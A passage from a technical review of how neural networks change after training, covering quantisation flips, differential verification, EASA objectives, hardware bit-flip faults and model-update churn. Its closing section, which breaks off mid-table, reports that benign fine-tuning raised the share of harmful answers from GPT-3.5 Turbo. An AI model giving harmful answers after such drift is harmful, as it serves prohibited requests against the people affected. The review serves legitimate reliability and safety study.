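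The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

|g(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |g(x′) − f(x′)|

The first term is the trained model's response to the input error, which the earlier stability analysis covers. The second is the difference between the two models at the perturbed input.

In the small network, an input error that changes x = (0.8, 0.3) to x′ = (0.7, 0.4) lowers the trained model's output by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5. At x′, h1 is 0.3, so storing its weight as 1.5 instead of 2 lowers the output by another 0.15, to 0.35. The total drop of 0.55 exceeds the margin of 0.5, so the alert disappears. The certificate for errors of up to 0.1 therefore no longer holds. A new exact analysis certifies only errors below 0.083, compared with 0.125 for the trained model.

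The converted network is less sensitive to its inputs, with a Lipschitz constant of 3 instead of 4. But it tolerates only smaller errors around (0.8, 0.3), because the conversion halved the margin there.

The second term must cover the perturbed inputs, so comparing the models on clean test data isn't enough. At (0.4, 0.5), the original network and the version without h2 both output 0. If both input readings are 0.1 too high, the original outputs −0.1, while the pruned version still outputs 0.

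The bound can also spare the developer a new stability proof. Exact analysis showed that errors of up to 0.1 around (0.8, 0.3) never take the trained model's output below 0.5, which is 0.1 above the threshold. Any conversion that changes the output by less than 0.1 throughout this box therefore keeps the alert on. Since h1 is at most 0.7 in the box, the output weight could fall from 2 to about 1.86. This limit is safe but somewhat stricter than necessary, because it combines worst cases that occur at different inputs. A new exact analysis would allow the weight to fall to 1.67, since h1 is well below 0.7 where the output is lowest.

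### Bounding the difference directly

To use this allowance, a developer needs a limit on the difference between the two models over a whole region. The obvious method is to calculate each model's output range and subtract. For the box around (0.8, 0.3), interval propagation gives 0.3 to 1.4 for the original network and 0.15 to 1.05 for the converted one. Subtracting these ranges only limits the difference to between −0.75 and 1.25, because the subtraction doesn't account for both models receiving the same input.

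Differential verification analyzes both networks together and tracks the difference between them at each step. In the small network, the hidden layers are identical, so the difference there is zero. In the output layer, only the weight on h1 differs, so the outputs differ by 0.5·h1. Since h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the difference lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and these bounds are exact.

In deeper networks, the difference from one layer feeds into the next. If a unit multiplies the value a by w in the first network and a′ by w′ in the second, the two products differ by

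w·a − w′·a′ = w·(a − a′) + (w − w′)·a′

The first part carries forward the difference built up so far, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. At a ReLU, the difference passes through unchanged if both values are positive and becomes zero if both are negative. In some other cases the tool has to approximate, but a ReLU never enlarges the difference.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced this method in *ReluDiff* and began with a very simple test, proving that two identical networks always give the same output. Of the existing verifiers, DeepPoly couldn't prove it and ReluVal ran out of time after several hours. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second. If the first bound is too loose, ReluDiff divides the input region and tries again on each part.

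For the main experiments, Paulsen and colleagues shortened networks' weights from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove 842 limits on how much the output changed. ReluDiff proved 745, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413. ReluDiff was much less successful on larger networks. On handwritten digits, with every pixel free to vary by 3 of its 255 grey levels, it proved all 100 cases for a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, in 78 seconds total. For a network with four layers of 1,024 units, it proved only 22 of 100, with half an hour allowed for each case.

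Teuber and colleagues improved on this with VeryDiff, which describes the possible differences as sums of shared error terms instead of separate intervals. They tested it on networks that had been pruned and, in some cases, trained further. On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved 352 output bounds, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, the general verifier that won the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 against 62, so a developer might sensibly run both.

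Tracking the difference between the original and converted models doesn't help to prove that they make the same decisions, and in these experiments it slowed the proofs down. Suppose conversion can change the gap between two outputs by up to 0.2. If the original's leading output is only 0.01 ahead, that limit can't rule out a different decision, and the proof has to cover every such close case.

Teuber and colleagues therefore suggest requiring equal decisions only where the original model is confident. Classifiers often use a formula called softmax to turn their outputs into confidences that add up to 100%. If one class has a confidence of at least δ, the gap between its output and every other output is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for 90% confidence. If converting the model changes every gap by less than this, the decision stays the same for every input on which the original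 was at least 90% confident.

This weaker requirement allows proofs over much larger regions. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Some guarantees were very narrow, however, and for three networks both tools could prove equal decisions only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident. The approach also relies on the original's confidence being meaningful, because where the original is confidently wrong, the new version will make the same error.

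*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies VeryDiff's method to two copies of one network that receive slightly different inputs. A developer could in principle use the same technique to bound both terms of the sum above. But differential verification works best when the two networks have the same structure and nearly the same weights. Its speed advantage can shrink as the weights diverge, so heavy compression is the hardest case.

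### Equal accuracy with different answers

The largest network in the ReluDiff experiments has about 4 million weights, and even small language models have hundreds of times as many. Developers of language models therefore compare the original and the compressed version on test questions. Most report only the accuracy of each, which can conceal many changed answers.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantised reward models, which score a language model's answers so that a developer can train it or select its best output. Each test case asks the reward model to pick the better of two answers. One model with a billion parameters gave these results before and after 4-bit quantisation:

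| | Quantised model right | Quantised model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | 2,579 | 60 | 2,639 |
| Original wrong | 59 | 287 | 346 |
| Total | 2,638 | 347 | 2,985 |

Accuracy fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, a net loss of one correct answer, but 119 decisions changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) defines the flip rate as the sum of these two kinds of change, whereas the change in accuracy is their difference. The flip rate misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which can occur when a question has more than two options.

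Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, as a measure of how compression affects a model. Up to 13.6% of answers flipped where accuracy changed by no more than 2%. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have added 20–40% to their figures. Pruning had a similar effect, and in one model flips rose steadily as they removed more weights, although accuracy barely changed.

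Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils because, according to Dutta and colleagues, a model's wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than its right ones and so change more easily. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the right answers to a set of exam questions and 13.2% of the wrong ones. A model with these rates that started with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong ones. With four options per question, about 18 of the 53 would become right if the three remaining options were equally likely. The actual share is usually higher because they aren't equally likely, which brings the gains closer to the losses.

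Shewale and colleagues describe the role of the margin with a simple formula. They treat quantisation as random noise with standard deviation σ added to the margin m, so that

probability of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. A decision whose margin equals σ flips 16% of the time, and one with twice that margin flips 2.3% of the time. Across 30 combinations of reward model and quantisation method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30. For language models that judge answers in words, it sometimes predicted too few. In the worst case it predicted 24% and the actual rate was 38%, so a developer can't rely on it as an upper limit.

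The formula helps explain why small models are more fragile. In the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 25% of decisions had margins below 2σ, compared with 7% in a model with 8 billion. Depending on the method, 4-bit quantisation changed 7–12% of the smallest model's decisions and 1.1–1.6% of the largest model's.

Whether the flips matter depends on how a developer uses the decisions. Shewale and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. Quantisation changed the selected solution for 15–66% of problems, depending on the model and method. It changed the final answer for only 3–10%, because many of the solutions reach the same answer. A developer who shows users the whole solution would therefore see many more differences than one who uses only the final answer.

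An average flip rate can also hide differences between groups of questions. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), 12.3% of the answers to questions about bisexual people switched between biased and unbiased after quantisation, but the shares that switched in each direction differed by only 1.1 percentage points, so an average bias score would have shown almost no effect.

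Counting flips is an incomplete measure, because a model's output can change a lot without changing its decision. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Quantisation to 4 bits flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers, but it could also shift the underlying scores towards those the model gives when the image data is replaced with an average. Some unchanged answers may therefore depend less on the image than before.

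### Different answers from identical weights

A comparison between an original and a quantised model usually changes more than the weights. The two versions may run in different software or process different numbers of requests at once, and some of the flips may come from these differences. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, a company preprint, measured these effects separately. They used two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list, for instance to identify what a bank customer wants. These are the numbers of changed decisions out of 2,400:

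| What changed | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Server restart, 16-bit, vLLM | 0 | 4 |
| Server restart, 8-bit, vLLM | 5 | 0 |
| Server restart, 4-bit, vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving software, 16-bit | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Eight requests at a time instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Different routine for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
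| Quantisation from 16 to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantisation from 16 to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

llama.cpp and vLLM are programs that run language models. The quantisation ranges cover one method in each program, and the serving software ranges cover two switches from one program to another.

The effect of 4-bit quantisation is clearly larger than any of the others. The effect of 8-bit quantisation is less clear, because one 8-bit version of the smaller model changed 21 decisions, while restarting the server with a 4-bit version changed 20. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that vLLM's 8-bit format would change decisions no more often than a restart, but it changed them more often.

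On a full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model got six fewer right than the original. It got 436 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 430 right that the original had missed. Roughly 135 other answers changed from one wrong answer to another.

Batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, can affect the result because it changes how the processor groups and orders additions. In this test, the software also padded shorter requests to the length of the longest in the batch. Blagojevich and Sunderland think padding probably caused the flips, but they did not test it separately.

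Why a restart should matter is less obvious, since the weights, settings and questions stay the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a vLLM bug report that gives one possible reason. When the server starts, a compiler times several versions of a fused operation and keeps the fastest. Small timing differences can make it choose a different version, which adds the numbers in a different order. In the report, servers that had chosen the same version gave identical outputs.

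Most differences of this kind are too small to change a decision. After a vLLM restart with the larger 16-bit model, only 6.7% of outputs were identical to the last bit, but just four of the 2,400 decisions changed. Effects can be larger when a model generates long texts, because one different word changes the input for every later word. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors.

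Quantisation and nondeterminism call for different responses. A developer accepts the flips from quantisation in exchange for a smaller model and can measure them once for a given version. Flips from a restart bring no such benefit, and a developer can reduce them by fixing the choice of routine or using routines whose results don't depend on the batch. Until the developer does this, a fair test of quantisation should include repeated runs of the original model, just as a test of paraphrases should include repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

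### What developers have to document and preserve

EASA's Issue 2 deals with these changes in four objectives:

| Objective | What the developer has to do | In the small network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM-06 | Document any optimisation after training that may affect behaviour, such as pruning or quantisation, and assess its effect | Record that 2 became 1.5 and how many alerts this removes |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation after training, with the tools and hardware it needs, and validate its effect | Name the conversion tool and compare the outputs before and after |
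| IMP-06 | Verify that implementation has not adversely altered the model's defined properties | Check again that errors of up to 0.1 leave the alert on at (0.8, 0.3) |
| IMP-07 | Identify how the training platform differs from the one used to verify the inference model, and assess the possible effect | Compare how the two machines round and add |

Under IMP-04, the developer confirms that no effect on behaviour is expected beyond the tolerances set in advance under objective IMP-01. The combined bound can guide the choice of these tolerances. In the small network, sensor errors leave a margin of only 0.1 for changes to the trained model, so a tolerance of 0.2 would be too large, even though it may seem small next to an output of 0.9.

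It isn't always obvious whether IMP-04 or LM-06 applies. EASA lists fixed-point arithmetic among the optimisations allowed during implementation, but converting weights to a fixed-point format is a form of quantisation. The change may stay within the tolerance if the format has enough bits, but it wouldn't with the three bits used in the example above, so the developer has to measure the effect before deciding which objective applies.

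IMP-06 starts with a list of the properties the model should keep. EASA expects that developers will need specific methods, such as formal methods, to verify these properties. Differential verification can supply much of the evidence for a small network with few inputs. No comparable proof is available for large image networks and language models, so developers have to rely mainly on tests.

EASA also mentions rerunning the same test set and getting the same results. If "results" means the overall score, the reward model in the table would almost pass, even though 119 of its decisions changed. Comparing both outputs and decisions case by case would be a much stronger check, but it still couldn't rule out unwanted behaviour that appears only after compression and only on inputs outside the test set.

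IMP-07 doesn't apply if the developer verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. This exemption is reasonable for a processor that always performs the same operations in the same order. EASA notes that graphics processors may not do so, and the restart results show that even identical settings on one machine can lead to different decisions. On such a platform, the developer would have to fix the order of operations, or repeat the verification over many restarts and include the observed variation in the tolerance.

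## Hardware faults in the stored or running model

A hardware fault can change a model at any time after deployment, and the system may show no sign of the change. Conversion and compression change the model before deployment, so the developer can test the result.

### Temporary and persistent faults

A chip stores each bit as an electrical state. A high-energy particle that hits the chip can reverse a stored bit or corrupt a value that the processor is still computing. Such hits are a constant concern in space but much rarer on the ground. Changes in temperature or voltage can cause similar errors. Repeated access to one row of memory cells can also make neighbouring rows lose charge. Finally, wear or variation in manufacturing can leave a defective circuit that always gives the same wrong signal.

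The right repair depends on how long the effect lasts:

| Fault | Duration | Does repeating the calculation help? | Does reloading the weights help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted intermediate value | One calculation | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Until something rewrites the weight | No | Yes |
| Defective circuit | Until someone replaces the chip | Not on the same circuit | No |

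Some hardware defects cause faults only intermittently. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) studies these faults separately because existing tools mainly simulate single temporary faults or permanent ones. Intermittent faults are hard to find because a chip may pass a diagnostic test and fail again later.

### Why the position of the bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent E is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the fraction F is at least 0 and less than 1. Except when E is 0 or 255, the number's value is

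±(1 + F) × 2^(E − 127)

The weight 2.0 in the small network has E = 128 and F = 0. With the input (0.8, 0.3), flipping one of its bits has these effects:

| Flipped bit | New weight | Output y | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0.9 | On |
| Lowest fraction bit | 2.00000024 | 0.90000012 | On |
| Highest fraction bit | 3 | 1.4 | On |
| Lowest exponent bit | 4 | 1.9 | On |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 | −0.1 | Off |
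| Sign bit | −2 | −1.1 | Off |

A flip that leaves this alert on can still cause an error on another input. At (0.9, 0.65), doubling the weight to 4 increases y from −0.05 to 0.45, and the system raises a false alert.

The network's nine parameters contain 288 bits. Flipping one bit at a time removes the alert at (0.8, 0.3) in 22 cases, including one where y is exactly 0.4. All 22 are exponent or sign bits, so flipping any one of the 207 fraction bits does not remove this alert.

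The weight 2.0 is unusual because flipping its highest exponent bit makes it smaller. Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, and the same flip multiplies them by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced one wrong output from a language model to such a flip, which raised an intermediate value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37.

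In formats shorter than 32 bits, the effect of a bit flip depends on the format. Float16, a 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, and flipping the highest one from 0 to 1 multiplies a small number by 65,536. BF16, also 16 bits long, has eight exponent bits, as many as the 32-bit format. They make up half of its bits instead of a quarter, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit one. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and a single flip can change it by at most 128 steps. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a flipped sign bit turns 85 into −43.

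This agrees with the ranking for language models in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026), where quantised integers recovered best from bit flips, followed by float16, the 32-bit format and BF16. But a format that does well on average can still, in rare cases, fail badly. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports trials with random flips in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three per 10,000 bits. Some trials damaged the model severely, and in some of those, flipping just one of the same bits was enough to reproduce the damage.

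### Bounds on weight errors

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, define stability under weight errors for a classifier that picks the class with the largest output. The input stays fixed, and each weight w may take any value ŵ with |ŵ − w| ≤ ε. If c is the correct class and f_j is the output for class j, the prediction is stable when

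f_c(ŵ) − max f_j(ŵ) > 0, with the maximum over all other classes j,

for every permitted combination of weights. The goal is to find the largest ε for which this holds. An exact answer is expensive, so Weng and colleagues put straight-line limits on each ReLU, as CROWN does for input errors, and search for the largest ε that these limits can certify.

If only one layer contains errors, the limit on the change in an output has a simple form when no ReLU can switch on or off:

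change ≤ ε × A × B

Here A is the sum of the sizes of the values entering the layer. B is the sum of the sizes of the factors by which the layer's units affect the output. For the small network at (0.8, 0.3):

- In the first layer, A = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and B = 2 + 1 = 3, so y changes by at most 3.3ε.
- In the output layer, A = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and B = 1, so y changes by at most 0.6ε.

The margin is 0.5. The alert therefore survives errors below 0.152 in all the first-layer weights, or errors below 0.83 in both output weights.

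When both layers contain errors, a wrong weight multiplies a hidden value that is also wrong, so the total change includes the product of the two errors, as in the comparison of an original and a converted network. In the small network's worst case, the two products of errors happen to cancel, so y falls by 3.9ε and the certified limit is 0.128. In deep networks, such products generally do not cancel. A chain of ten weights, each equal to 1 and each up to 10% too high, can turn an input of 1 into 1.1^10 ≈ 2.59, whereas adding the ten errors would give 2. Width also matters, because a unit with 1,000 inputs adds up 1,000 weight errors.

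Weng and colleagues calculated limits for the last four layers of a ten-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They also measured the weight changes in a deliberate attack that cut its accuracy from 97.8% to about 94%:

| Layer | Certified weight error | Largest weight change in the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

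Weng and colleagues take the matching trend in the two columns as evidence that earlier layers are more vulnerable. However, from layer 10 to layer 7 the certified error shrinks about 4,000-fold, while the damaging change falls by less than half. Most of the fall in the certified error therefore probably comes from the method, whose approximations, as they acknowledge, become looser with each layer the bound passes through.

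*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), by Tsai and colleagues, bounds how much weight errors can reduce the gap between two classes' scores. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) calls those bounds pessimistic and gives a formula for the smallest weight change that changes a prediction. The formula uses a Lipschitz constant with respect to the parameters, much as the certified radius for input errors uses one with respect to the inputs.

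### Why small-error bounds don't cover exponent faults

The limit of 0.128 for the small network covers a flip in any of the 20 lowest bits of the weight 2.0, but not the flip that sets the weight to 0, which is an error of 2. Raising ε to 2 would not help, because the analysis would then have to allow every weight to be wrong by 2 at once, and no certificate would hold. Some flips also turn a weight into infinity, which no finite ε covers.

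A more useful proof treats a fault as a short list of values that the affected weight could take. For example, in a 4-bit integer format, one flipped bit can turn −1 only into 7, −5, −3 or −2. BFAVerifier, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, first calculates conservative bounds on the network's output for such lists, then uses an exact mixed-integer method if the result is inconclusive. They tested it on quantised networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units and one to four flipped bits. For most of these networks, it proved that no permitted flip breaks the required property, and it was up to 30 times faster than analysing every altered network separately.

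These proofs assume that faults affect very few parameters, by default one. Like the proofs for input errors, they cover a stated input region. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion possible single-bit flips to check for each input, so developers have to rely on experiments.

### What fault-injection experiments found

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers deliberately alter a bit or a circuit and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. A fault is harmless if the output stays the same. It is detectable if the program crashes, hangs or reports an error. It causes silent data corruption, also called a silent error, if the program finishes normally with a wrong result.

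Three recent experiments give very different proportions:

| Experiment | Fault | Harmless | Detectable | Silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai and colleagues | One flipped bit during a language model's calculations | 78% | About 20% | About 1% |
| Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* | One permanent defect in a simulated data-centre GPU | Not reported | 28,000 cases | 25,000 cases |
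| Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* | Proton beam on a board running an image classifier | Not observable | 7 events | 2 events |

Chai and colleagues tested six language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. Most detectable errors were crashes from invalid memory addresses. In a separate set of 3,000 runs per model, about 1% of runs had silent errors. This figure assumes that the 200 silent errors they report are the total for all six models, which fits their results for individual bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit caused silent errors in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

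The share of runs with a crash or a wrong output rose from 21.7% with one bit flip per run to 85.6% with eight. If the flips acted independently, the expected share with eight would be 1 − 0.783^8 = 85.9%. This suggests that in these models one fault does little to mask or worsen the effects of another.

Tung and colleagues, several of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, simulated individual logic gates that were stuck at 0 or 1. They ran 63 short test programs, not whole neural networks, and counted any difference in the output memory as a silent error. A neural network could have absorbed some of these differences, which partly explains the high proportion of silent errors. The study is more informative about the form of the errors than about how often they occur. About 51% of the corrupted values were zero, and only 1% were infinity or invalid numbers. Among the values with other bit flips,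 more than 60% had several wrong bits, and exponent bits were the least affected.

Most experiments on language models flip one bit at a random position. Judging by Tung and colleagues' results, these experiments probably introduce too many exponent errors and too few multi-bit errors to represent a defective GPU. They may still be a reasonable model of errors caused by particle strikes.

Memon and colleagues used real radiation in their experiment. The network ran on a board without error-correcting memory and classified images in blocks of 100, drawn from a pool of ten images. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although the pool contained no birds. The answers arrived at the usual speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings looked normal. The wrong answers ended with a scheduled reload of the accelerator, so nobody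 knows how long they would have continued.

Those 39 errors took less than a second, at about 23 milliseconds per image. They came from a single event, so counting them as 39 faults would greatly overstate how often the hardware fails. All nine events occurred when the beam was wide enough to cover the board's main memory as well as the processor. But the wide-beam runs came after the board had already absorbed a dose of radiation, so Memon and colleagues don't conclude that the memory was the cause.

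Huang and colleagues measured how bit flips affect the accuracy of three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. They injected one flip at a time, repeating this ten times for each question in 13 sets of tasks. The largest average loss was 5 percentage points, on a programming test where the fault-free models solved 42% of the problems. As with compression, accuracy can stay the same even when some answers change.

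Faults in stored weights did more damage than faults in single calculations when the model wrote long answers. On the programming test, a fault while the model read the prompt lowered accuracy to 38.2% if it hit a weight and to 40.2% if it hit an intermediate value. This is expected because a wrong weight affects every later word.

Huang and colleagues also found that errors in the last three or four blocks of layers did the most harm, even though the certified limits are smallest for earlier layers. The two results are compatible because the limits are calculated as if every later layer amplified an early error as much as possible, while in practice later layers often dampen it. An error near the end has few layers left to dampen it. In one of the Llama models that Chai and colleagues tested, however, the first layer was by far the most vulnerable.

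### Protection and its cost

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group of data bits. A common version adds 8 bits to every 64, which increases memory use by 12.5%. It can correct any single flipped bit in a group and detect any two, so it would repair each of the 22 flips that remove the alert in the small network. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes that such memory deals with storage faults and studies only calculation errors. That assumption is reasonable for isolated flips, but the common code cannot correct two flips in one weight. In one of Huang and colleagues' models, two flips lowered average accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 64.0% for one.

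Error-correcting memory doesn't protect the circuits that do the calculations. Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU with protected memory and caches and still found 25,000 silent errors.

Checksums can find many of these calculation errors. Suppose the small network processes (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). The value x1 − x2 is 0.5 for the first input and −0.5 for the second, so the results should add up to 0. The checksum compares this sum with x1 − x2 for the summed inputs, (1.1, 1.1), which is also 0. If a fault turns the 0.5 into 0.9, the two values no longer match. But if the stored weight on x1 has changed from 1 to 0.5, both values are −0.55 and the check misses the error. To find such errors, the system needs a reference value that it calculated from the weights while they were known to be correct.

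Huang and colleagues applied checksums of this kind only to the most sensitive matrix multiplications, which prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss from faults. They estimate that selective checking takes about 31% of the work of checking every multiplication, but they did not report the extra running time.

With floating-point numbers, a checksum needs a tolerance for rounding, so small errors can go undetected. Integer arithmetic allows an exact comparison. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes SProbe, a checksum method that detected all 60 faults in a test, repaired 59 and recalculated the remaining result. With only 60 trials, the true share of missed faults could be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Another checksum method, TR-ABFT, detected none of ten faults that were confined to one row of the result, so detection depends heavily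 on the pattern of errors.

Range limits reject values outside the range seen in normal operation. They take little computation and stop enormous numbers from spreading through the network, but they miss wrong values that fall within that range. For inputs between 0 and 1, the small network's output lies between −1 and 2. A check for this range would catch only 5 of the 22 flips that remove the alert. It would miss the change from 2 to 0, because the resulting output of −0.1 is within the range. Tung and colleagues' results imply a similar weakness on GPUs. A range that includes zero can catch at most 49% of the corrupted values they found, and a check for only infinity and invalid numbers would catch 1%.

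Another option is to use a more fault-tolerant number format in the sensitive layers. Huang and colleagues switched some of them from float16 to 8-bit integers. On one set of science questions, accuracy under faults rose from 81.8% to 83.0%, but accuracy without faults fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. The change would improve average accuracy only if faults affected more than about 39% of answers, far more than in any usable system, so it makes sense only if errors from faults are much more harmful than ordinary mistakes.

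The most general protection is to do the calculation more than once. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error requires twice the computation, and correcting it by majority vote requires three times as much. Huang and colleagues reduced this by repeating only the calculation of the first token, which is a word or part of a word. This detected 82% of harmful calculation faults and increased the time to produce the first token by 3.4%. It can't protect later tokens, and if a stored weight is wrong, both calculations may give the same wrong token. Keeping independent copies of the weights on separate chips avoids the problem of a shared wrong weight, but the check must then allow for harmless rounding differences between the chips or compare only their decisions.

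A system can also test itself by running inputs with known correct answers. On the board in the proton beam, running one known image after every ten ordinary ones would have revealed the "bird" sequence within ten wrong answers, using about 10% more computation. The known images should come from different classes, since a classifier stuck on "horse" would pass a test that used only images of horses.

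For space software, ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends a "safety cage", a set of processes that run alongside the model to keep the system out of catastrophic states. The cage can respond to a dangerous output whether the cause is radiation, a bad sensor or a mistake in the training data. The handbook does not apply to Category A software, the most critical class.

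## Further training and model updates

Developers often update a model after release because new data have arrived or users have reported errors. They can fine-tune it, retrain the same architecture from scratch, or replace it with a different model. Unlike compression, where any difference from the original outputs counts as an error, an update is supposed to change some outputs. However, ordinary training does not limit how much the other outputs change.

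In the small network, correcting the output at one input can also change the output at others. At (0.9, 0.65) the output is −0.05, so the system raises no alert. Suppose an operator reports that it should have raised one, and the developer fine-tunes the network towards an output of 0.5 there. A single training step that changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on this output is enough, and no parameter changes by more than 0.09. But the same step raises the output at (0.5, 0.35) from 0.30 to 0.64. If the system was correct not to raise an alert there before, it now raises a false one.

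Each update is also a new training run, so the stability of the learning algorithm matters again. To estimate how many predictions would change by chance alone, a developer can retrain on the old data with different random choices and count the predictions that differ.

### Churn and negative flips

Predictive churn is the share of cases on which the old and new models give different predictions. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90% to 92%:

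| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update gains 50 correct answers and loses 30, a net improvement of 20. The negative flip rate, as *ELODI* (2022) defines it, is 30/1,000, or 3%. Some reports might instead divide by the 900 cases the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. Churn is at least 8%, because 80 answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. It could be as high as 13% if the new model gives a different wrong answer in all 50 cases that both models got wrong.

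The two accuracy figures are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 80. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a similar example, in which models with 90% and 91% accuracy can have churn between 1% and 19%.

Of the new model's 80 errors, 30 are on inputs that the old model got right. People who have learned when to distrust the old model now have to watch for errors in unfamiliar places. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, warn that such flips erode users' trust and make the human-model team less effective.

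The table also helps to judge whether the improvement is real. If gains and losses were equally likely, 80 changes would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 30 about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The update may still be unacceptable. For example, all 30 losses could be night landings, and the model would then fail a requirement for night landings even though its average had improved.

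Flips caused by quantisation mostly affect decisions with small margins, but flips caused by updates are less predictable. According to *ELODI*, negative flips typically include both cases close to the decision boundary and mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence. A developer therefore can't find them all by rechecking only the cases on which the old model was unsure.

### Limiting regressions

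One way to reduce negative flips is to penalise the new model during training for moving away from the old one:

cost = error against the label + w × distance from the old model's output

If w is the same for every example, the penalty also preserves the old model's mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces focal distillation, which gives more weight to examples that the old model classified correctly. In the example above, focal distillation would pull the new model towards the old one mainly on the 900 right answers and leave the new model freer to correct the other 100.

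The developer has to run the old model on the training examples, which takes some extra computation. A large penalty weight w also restricts what the new model can learn, and the penalty keeps predictions stable on other inputs only if those inputs resemble the training examples.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips further, without loss of accuracy, by using an ensemble as the reference model. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs the system combines. Averaging probably helps because it cancels some of the accidental differences between training runs. Running an ensemble in service would multiply the computation needed for each prediction, so *ELODI* aims for a similar reduction in a single network, although the developer still has to train the ensemble.

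Adam and colleagues instead keep the old model running and combine its predictions with the new model's. They report fewer flips than with earlier methods, using fewer resources than an ensemble. But the system has to store and run two networks, and any stability proof has to cover both networks and the rule that combines them.

Accuracy also depends on which old answers the rule keeps. If it kept the old answer in a random half of the 80 disagreements, it would avoid 15 of the 30 losses but give up 25 of the 50 gains, and accuracy would be 91%. A perfect rule would reach 95%. Comparing the two models' confidence could bring accuracy closer to 95%, but it would fail on the negative flips that the new model makes with high confidence.

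### Weaker refusals after harmless training

These methods compare models on the task they were trained for. A language model can do many other things, and fine-tuning for one task can change the rest. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, provided early evidence of this with two models that are now old. They fine-tuned the models on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that received the worst score after one pass through the training data:

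| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
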